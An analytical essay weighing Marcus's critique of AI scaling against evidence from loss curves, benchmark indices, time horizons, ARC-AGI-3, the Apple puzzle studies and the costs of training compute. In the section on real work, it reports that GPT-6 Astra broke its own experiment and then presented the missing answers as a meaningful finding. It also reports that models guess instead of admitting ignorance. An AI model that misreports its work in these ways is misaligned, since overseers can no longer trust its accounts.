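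These scores don't depend much on Anthropic's choice of tests. On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.7, almost exactly Kaplan's figure, and o3 scores 147.1, about two points below his.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is the hardest to reconcile with treating loss as a measure of intelligence, because GPT-4.5 has the lower loss but also the lower score. A limit that allowed o3 but stopped any model with a lower loss would have ruled out GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, so a low loss is good evidence that a model has a certain strength, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the text, yet it could be arbitrarily capable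 at everything else.

Prediction still matters. GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, and the two are the fairest pair in the table for judging what lower loss brings because neither has the long reasoning stage. Better data or later training may account for some of that gap, but the pattern agrees with the nearly linear relation between compression and benchmark scores that Huang and colleagues found in 2024, before reasoning models existed. How well a model predicted text was a good guide to its ability as long as companies did little else to improve their models.

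According to Raschka, later training lets a model access the knowledge it gained in pretraining, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools and files, lets it apply that knowledge to a task. If he is right, models could keep improving for a long time at constant loss but may eventually run short of knowledge to draw on. Pachocki's account of 2026 is consistent with that. As KIberblick reports it, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread once OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI already had reasoning models by then, so the better pretrained model seems to have made a difference. But Pachocki is describing events at his own company, and he doesn't separate the effect of lower loss from the effects of other changes.

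### Gains at fixed loss in downloadable models

Kaplan's pairs are striking partly because he chose them to make a point. Ivanov used every suitable model he could run, which gave him 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. After adjusting their losses for differences between tokenizers, he estimated that downloadable reasoning models improved at 52% of the overall rate even when their loss stayed the same.

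He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the loss of its pretrained version and its release date. The date stands in for everything that improved over time apart from prediction. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the overall rise among the best downloadable models, which was 13.3 points a year. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores.

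Having only 19 models weakens the estimate. Newer models tend to have both lower losses and better later training, so it is hard to separate their effects. Ivanov got noticeably different results when he limited the analysis to one developer's models, although 52% stayed within the margin of error each time. He also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine.

Even so, by this rough estimate, a loss curve misses about half of the progress in the downloadable models and almost all of it at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025. This counts against the pure scaling thesis, but it doesn't support Marcus's broader claim of diminishing returns, because it means that capability kept rising in the years when OpenAI's loss curve looked worst.

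### Loss and general intelligence

No value of the loss corresponds to AGI. The floor, E, is the loss of a perfect predictor. A system might do the full range of human intellectual work well before its loss reaches E, or it might get very close to E and still be unable to do some of that work.

Pachocki admits that nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's code either. If it is 0.6, OpenAI nearly halved the removable loss between GPT-4 and the newest model, from 0.31 to 0.16. If it is 0.3, the same improvement cut the removable loss by only a quarter. Pachocki points out that close to the floor, very small reductions might correspond to large jumps in ability. So a curve that flattened again in 2027 could mean that progress was ending or that models were making their most important gains.

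A loss curve is also a poor measure of the failures Marcus cares about most, because loss is an average and his cases are rare. Suppose one token in a million comes from a situation unlike anything in training, and a better model cuts the loss on those tokens from 10 to 1. Its average loss would fall by 0.000009. The fall from GPT-4 to OpenAI's newest model was more than 16,000 times as large, so a company could fix every such failure without visibly changing its loss curve.

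The material used to test a model is usually similar to its training data, even when the model hasn't seen it before. OpenAI's held-out code, for example, resembles the other code its models trained on. Marcus's copying network could have had a very low loss on a test of only even numbers, yet it failed on odd ones. A lower average loss on familiar kinds of text therefore doesn't show whether a model can handle distribution shift. Measuring that requires tests that deliberately differ from the training data.

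Loss is much better suited to forecasting how well a larger model will predict text, and to showing early when a training run is going wrong, than to forecasting the model's abilities. Pachocki has seen more loss data than almost anyone, and he says he doesn't know which abilities will appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, or whether anyone is testing for them today. If companies published loss together with the compute behind each model, outsiders could check whether returns to pretraining were falling faster than the formulas imply, as Marcus claimed in 2024.

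## What benchmarks show about general ability

In 2022 Marcus dismissed the measures that were improving with scale because they showed only how well a model predicts words. Most of the scores people quote now measure whether a model solved a mathematics problem, repaired a program or won a game. His objection can still apply to them in a different form, because a model might pass a test without having the general ability it is meant to measure, much as a student can pass an exam by memorising past papers.

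### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models get almost nothing right and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI deals with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 of them. The method, item response theory, is one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and assumes that:

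score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the benchmark's slope is 1, models one, two and three units more capable score 73%, 88% and 95%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap enough to link them.

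Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, with a confidence interval from 115 to 133. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with about 154. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. The best score rose by about 28 points in the 32 months after GPT-4 and by about 20 in the next 12. Differences of two or three points mean little, because scores change as new results come in. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed it at 169 in late October.

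Lee also split the index by field, and the results show that the abilities it averages can vary separately. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

The index has risen faster since April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines how general that change was. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines fitted best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

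The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at these conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that sped up draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This is roughly the pattern Marcus predicted in 2025. The acceleration in those fields is still real, but the pattern is a reason not to assume the same speed elsewhere.

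METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) after October 2025 as in the year and a half before, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also covers only one company, which Todd had earlier described as behind on the ECI and possibly catching up.

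### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records their times. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes, or fail a two-hour one.

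Time horizons have grown quickly. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's plot later showed a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth in a year, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended the test with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

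The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much better established than any one model's horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the people who failed a task raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could be biased, however, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

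The newest models are the hardest to measure because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test was nearly saturated, and METR had often estimated, not measured, how long its longest tasks take humans.

A 50% success rate is also a generous standard. Todd, using a slightly higher estimate for the same model, gives a horizon of 14 hours at 50% but only one hour at 80%. Fitting the curve to those two figures gives about 13 minutes at 90% and eight seconds at 99%, though the 99% figure is unreliable because a handful of faulty tasks would distort that end of the curve. Stronger models have appeared since, but Marcus's argument is about reliability, and the famous version of the plot, which uses the 50%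 standard, doesn't show what models can do in jobs where one failure in ten is too many.

### Work that has no answer key

Epoch AI tested whether high benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work by giving models tasks from its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart, the October 2026 trial used 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each of the six models received about the same context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

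*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who understood the experiment would have noticed that the set-up was broken.

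Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the missing requirements may be the hard ones. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task except a simple chart-making one, which Epoch AI dropped from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

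Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI, an index of benchmarks. That gap is good evidence that such an index misses something employers care about. Whatever it misses can improve quickly, since the best score a month earlier was 65%. However, eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the graders knew what they wanted.

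Scores on a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, are lower but also rising. Agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges compare the results with work by paid professionals. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out and on 15.8% by the time the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The later score is from Claude Fable 5, which already has two successors, and some of the gain may come from better software around the model.

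METR added judgment tasks to its update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. The test-design result matters as much to supporters of scaling as to Marcus, because designing a good test is close to the work that would let AI improve itself.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) thinks the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

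### Easy questions

Simple errors have become rare but still occur. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

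The drop from 97% to 86% under the stricter scoring rule means that many errors are scattered, with a model answering a question correctly once and then getting the same question, or a near copy, wrong. If the model had always failed the same 3% of questions and answered the rest correctly, it would have scored 97% under both scoring rules. Five independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed about 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86). A person's score would also fall under the stricter scoring rule, because people make careless mistakes. But someone who has grasped a rule seldom fails to apply it when the wording changes, and Marcus says these networks lack that kind of reliability.

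Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. In Marcus's short trial in 2025, GPT-5 also failed mainly on images. These failures may reflect trouble taking in pictures more than an inability to follow a rule.

Another weakness is that models guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, which lets a model say that it doesn't know. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share on which it guessed. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59%. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published the month before, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

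A model with a higher rate can still give fewer wrong answers overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 6 of the other 10 incorrectly has a rate of 60%. One that answers 40 correctly and 12 of the other 60 incorrectly has a rate of only 20%, even though it gives twice as many wrong answers.

Marcus attributes hallucination to the lack of an explicit store of facts. But large language models of the same generation differ by a factor of fifteen in how often they guess, and their rates should be broadly similar if that were the whole explanation. Developers can evidently train a model to decline to answer instead of guessing, and some have chosen to do so much more than others. Declining doesn't supply the missing fact, so Marcus can still argue that an explicit store would be better.

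### New games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to what Marcus's copying experiment measured. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

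GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In the announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. He described it as better at exploring unfamiliar environments and quicker to learn how.

The software company MindStudio points out that OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on the same chart had played under less favourable conditions. This makes the improvement over those models look larger than it was. The difference in conditions matters less for judging what GPT-6 Astra can do, since a person playing a game also remembers the previous move. MindStudio adds that the ARC Prize team regards the result as a real step change in interactive reasoning but not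 as proof of general intelligence.

This benchmark result is the hardest to fit with Marcus's argument, because the player has to learn an unfamiliar game without being given the rules, by forming a hypothesis and changing it when it fails. The result also weakens Sutton's complaint that a language model in use doesn't learn from what happens, though what the model learns here lasts only as long as its record of the game. But the games have fixed rules and a clear way to win, conditions that suit reinforcement learning. A model can play them very well and still misread its own failed experiment, as GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch AI.

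### The two Apple studies

Marcus has relied heavily on two papers by researchers at Apple. The first, *GSM-Symbolic* by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), tested whether models could do school arithmetic or were only familiar with the usual questions. The team took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A pupil who knows the method should do equally well on every version.

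Most of the 25 models did slightly worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For the best models the difference was tiny. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the original benchmark and 94.9% on the new versions. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues replied that chance could explain the drop for most of the models.

Scores fell much further in a second test in the same paper, which added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With remarks like this, GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points to 63%, and one small model lost more than 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were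 reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning. Marcus saw the same weakness that Jia and Liang had found in 2017 with their irrelevant sentences.

Pupils also learn that word problems seldom contain irrelevant facts, so a model that tries to use every number may be applying a sensible habit too broadly. The reasoning model o1-preview lost 17.5 points, about half as many as GPT-4o, which suggests the weakness was already shrinking. All these models are now more than two years old. *Humanity's First Exam* also uses close variants of easy questions, and today's best models miss very few of them on a single try. The inconsistency is the main part of the Apple result that still holds.

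The second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues (2025), used four puzzles that the team could make gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and a stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

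"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, compared ordinary models with reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on those of middling difficulty, and both scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost always solve the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Marcus asked in a headline whether the paper was a knockout blow for language models.

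*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) was the best-known reply. Alex Lawsen wrote it partly as a joke, with an AI model as co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. The Apple team had counted models' failure to solve these puzzles as a failure of reasoning. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits, and said that models did well with fifteen discs when he asked for a short program that prints the moves.

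The point about impossible puzzles is correct, but the point about output limits explains only part of the result. If each move takes about ten tokens, thirteen discs need some 82,000 tokens, which is over the 64,000 limit. Ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing by then. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and reached a similar conclusion. Models handled solvable crossings with more than 100 pairs, but they still stumbled on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time.

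Later that year Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant solved the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model and took a vote among several answers. So a model that would fail at a long solution on its own can be part of a system that completes one. But people had divided up the task and supplied the strategy, so Marcus can still argue that the model didn't find the rule and follow it by itself.

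Marcus also replied that a model that writes code to solve a puzzle is using explicit symbols, and so supports his case for hybrid systems. Even if he is right, a model that can write a correct general program for any number of discs has represented the rule in some form. The Apple paper's result then shows that the model has trouble carrying out a thousand steps by hand, as most people would.

### Leaked questions and full marks

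A high benchmark score means less if the questions were in the model's training data, because the model may be recalling answers it appears to work out. This problem, called contamination, arises because benchmarks circulate on the internet and developers train models on text from the internet. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) measured it by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Contamination had inflated the scores of some families of models, which scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets, so contamination explained little of what they could do.

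Epoch AI made a similar check with a video game. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty of *Slay the Spire*, a game nearly a decade old with plenty of published advice, but only 17% at the hardest setting. The researchers then tested the model on the sequel, which came out in 2026. It won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, but that rate is still too high for a player relying only on old advice. Top human players win about 85% at the original's hardest setting and 95% at the sequel's.

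Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks, but it doesn't stop developers from training on thousands of similar tasks. This is legitimate, since people also learn by practising, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of how a model will handle anything else, as in Sutskever's example of the over-practised student.

Another difficulty is saturation. Once models get nearly everything right, scores no longer separate good models from better ones, and they flatten whether or not progress has slowed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was created because models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. Its makers collected 3,000 questions at the limits of expert knowledge and rejected any that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). With those questions excluded, GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's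 Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%.

Some benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, keep questions that existing models got wrong and remove those they got right. This exaggerates both the early failure and the later progress. A new model that knows just as much as the old ones but has different gaps would score higher, because it could answer some of the questions they missed. Questions chosen this way are useful for finding models' weaknesses but give a poor estimate of how common those weaknesses are.

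### Faster or slower depends on the scale

Suppose that three successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on a test.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | How progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 90% | 99% | Slowing: up 40 points, then 9 |
| Errors per 100 questions | 50 | 10 | 1 | Speeding up: cut fivefold, then tenfold |
| Logarithm of the odds of success | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | Almost steady: up 2.2, then 2.4 |

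All three rows describe the same results. The ECI uses the third kind of measure, so its equal steps reflect the formula Epoch AI chose, not a discovery about intelligence. The second row matters most for a self-driving car, where each error might kill someone, but the first may be enough for a tool that suggests ideas to a mathematician, who can discard the bad ones.

Time horizons have the same problem. By Cotra's figures, the best horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in ten weeks, which was more than all earlier progress when counted in hours but only about one and a quarter doublings. METR plots doublings, but these don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.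 A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in the early years may have come from models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

How much progress a model appears to make also depends on which models it is compared with. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, Todd noted that it showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but was roughly on trend according to outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version. A reader replied that the charts for both comparisons used the same Anthropic scores. One chart compared Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models, and the other compared it with models from every company.

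When Marcus announced diminishing returns in 2024, he didn't specify a scale for measuring capability, and most people who announce acceleration don't either. Claims that one model is more capable than another are easier to support because they don't depend on the units. Nobody seriously doubts that Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-4.

### What would count against each side

Marcus's claim about what language models can learn without symbolic tools would be wrong if such a model matched people on kinds of task its developers had never prepared it for, and consistently did so even when someone changed the wording or added irrelevant facts. ARC-AGI-3 supplies part of that evidence. A stricter test would use a new kind of puzzle, report each model's first attempt without special software, and have people take it under the same rules. Marcus could still answer that success isn't comprehension,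 but he would then need to name something that comprehension lets people do and the model can't.

Supporters of scaling must expect gains to spread beyond the abilities that are easy to measure. If several more models, each with much more compute, kept improving in mathematics and code while METR's staff still found none of the models' test designs useful, the gains would not be spreading, and that would count strongly against the extended scaling thesis. For now, Fable 5.2's score on Epoch AI's tasks suggests that the gains are spreading. The test would be a better guide if Epoch AI replaced the tasks regularly, because companies that want a high score can train for the old ones.

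## How much of the progress came from larger and costlier training runs

When Marcus announced in November 2024 that scaling had reached diminishing returns, he added that the economics of language models would "likely never make sense", partly because training costs rise as companies scale. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosures cast doubt on two assumptions behind this complaint: that companies spend most of their money on enormous training runs, and that better models come mainly from making those runs bigger.

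### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set records. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company's models need.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability over the past few years to algorithmic progress, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or doing any training run above 10^26 operations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

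McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform*. If it covered only pretraining, it would mean little, since a company could pretrain a small model and then spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning. The figure does not include experiments or abandoned runs, which are not part of training the finished model.

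Developers often train a smaller model partly on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a method called distillation, and the smaller model's compute total may also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, suggests in the same thread that Claude Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability this way from the larger Mythos 5. If so, some of the models trained with less compute depended on one trained with more.

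Nesov also points out that "most" allows exceptions. He thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 operations, and he uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the disclosure does not show that the year's best model came from a small run.

Outsiders cannot check the figure, and Anthropic benefits from looking efficient. But the disclosure also has drawbacks for the company. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

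### The price of a run

A chip's speed and hourly price give a rough estimate of what a training run costs. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its usual precision. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another, so the estimate here uses an assumed 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and an assumed price of $2 for an hour on one chip.

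10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations a second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. With 25,000 chips, the run would take just under four months.

If each chip did only 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour, the same run would cost about $280 million. Training with less precise, 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the cost, because the chips handle them about twice as fast. Under any of these assumptions, a run below Anthropic's ceiling costs hundreds of millions of dollars at most. Under the original assumptions, Nesov's figure for Fable 5 implies a cost of about $420 million.

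Earlier Claude models cost less to train. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a correction by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. A typical Claude run may therefore cost a few times more now, but Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold every year.

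Other companies have done larger training runs without getting better models. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $700 million at the same rates. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, and by that November the best score was 154. Any Claude model that set an overall record in 2026 therefore scored above 154, and by Kaplan's account some record-setting models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

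### The ten-billion-dollar report

Marcus cites a reported cost of $10 billion for developing the Claude 5.5 family. At the rates above, that would buy five billion chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^27 operations, which is 72 times Anthropic's ceiling for most of its models.

The family has three models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Even if training each one had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, the three runs together would have cost about $1.25 billion, or an eighth of the reported sum. If the report is right, nearly all the money went to something other than the final runs.

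According to the company's accounts, Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was about $18.9 billion. If research took two-thirds of that, roughly its share in the first half of the year, it came to about $12.6 billion. A development cost of $10 billion would be about four-fifths of that research spending, so the figure is plausible only if it includes most of the company's research compute over many months, all attributed to one model family, or if it includes other costs such as salaries.

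Epoch AI found a similar gap at OpenAI. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and other research.

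Experiments cost so much because developers try many ideas for each one they keep. A thousand trials, each a thousandth the size of the final run, use as much compute as the run itself. Developers also have to test some ideas at a tenth of full size, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and ten of these tests together use as much compute as the final run.

The price of the final training run can be misleading. In its technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.6 million, for 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and said this left out earlier research and experiments. The company had reportedly bought about 50,000 chips worth around $1 billion, according to The Decoder.

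Anthropic has started to publish some information about how it divides its research compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that research led by AI systems used about 12% of that compute over one week in July 2026, and safety work about 6%. Neither figure gives the share that went to final training runs.

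Marcus is right that each new generation of models costs billions of dollars, but mostly wrong about what the money buys. Much of it pays for finding better methods, though not the symbolic ones he recommends. The companies value what they find. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

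### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. If a 2025 model needs 10^25 operations to reach a given score and a 2026 model needs 2 × 10^24, efficiency has improved fivefold.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to loss in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which compute became more effective over time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement in that period than better methods did.

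In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other colleagues measured progress by capability, using the statistical method behind the ECI. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Reinforcement learning could explain the higher figure if it made models more capable without much change in loss.

To compare the two sources of progress, researchers multiply them to get effective compute, the amount a developer would need to match today's results with last year's methods. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

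share from compute = ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln 6) = 1.39 / 3.18 ≈ 44%

The result depends heavily on the growth rates.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.8 times | 11 times | 57% |
| 4 times | 6 times | 24 times | 44% |
| 2 times | 6 times | 12 times | 28% |

The last row may best describe a company that keeps most of its runs under a fixed ceiling. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated therefore fits the higher estimate of efficiency gains. But at the rate Ho and colleagues found in 2024, fourfold growth in compute would still account for more than half of the progress.

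In these estimates, "algorithmic progress" means whatever improvement the growth in training compute doesn't explain, so it includes better data and knowledge distilled from larger models as well as better algorithms. It can also include inference compute. If a model scores higher because it writes ten times as much reasoning before it answers, a measure based only on training compute counts the gain as greater efficiency, even though the extra computation costs money. Part of the apparent progress in methods may therefore be another kind of scaling, which supports the extended scaling thesis more than the pure one.

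### Methods that need scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the measured efficiency gain depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They tested important innovations one at a time in small models and surveyed published results for others, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

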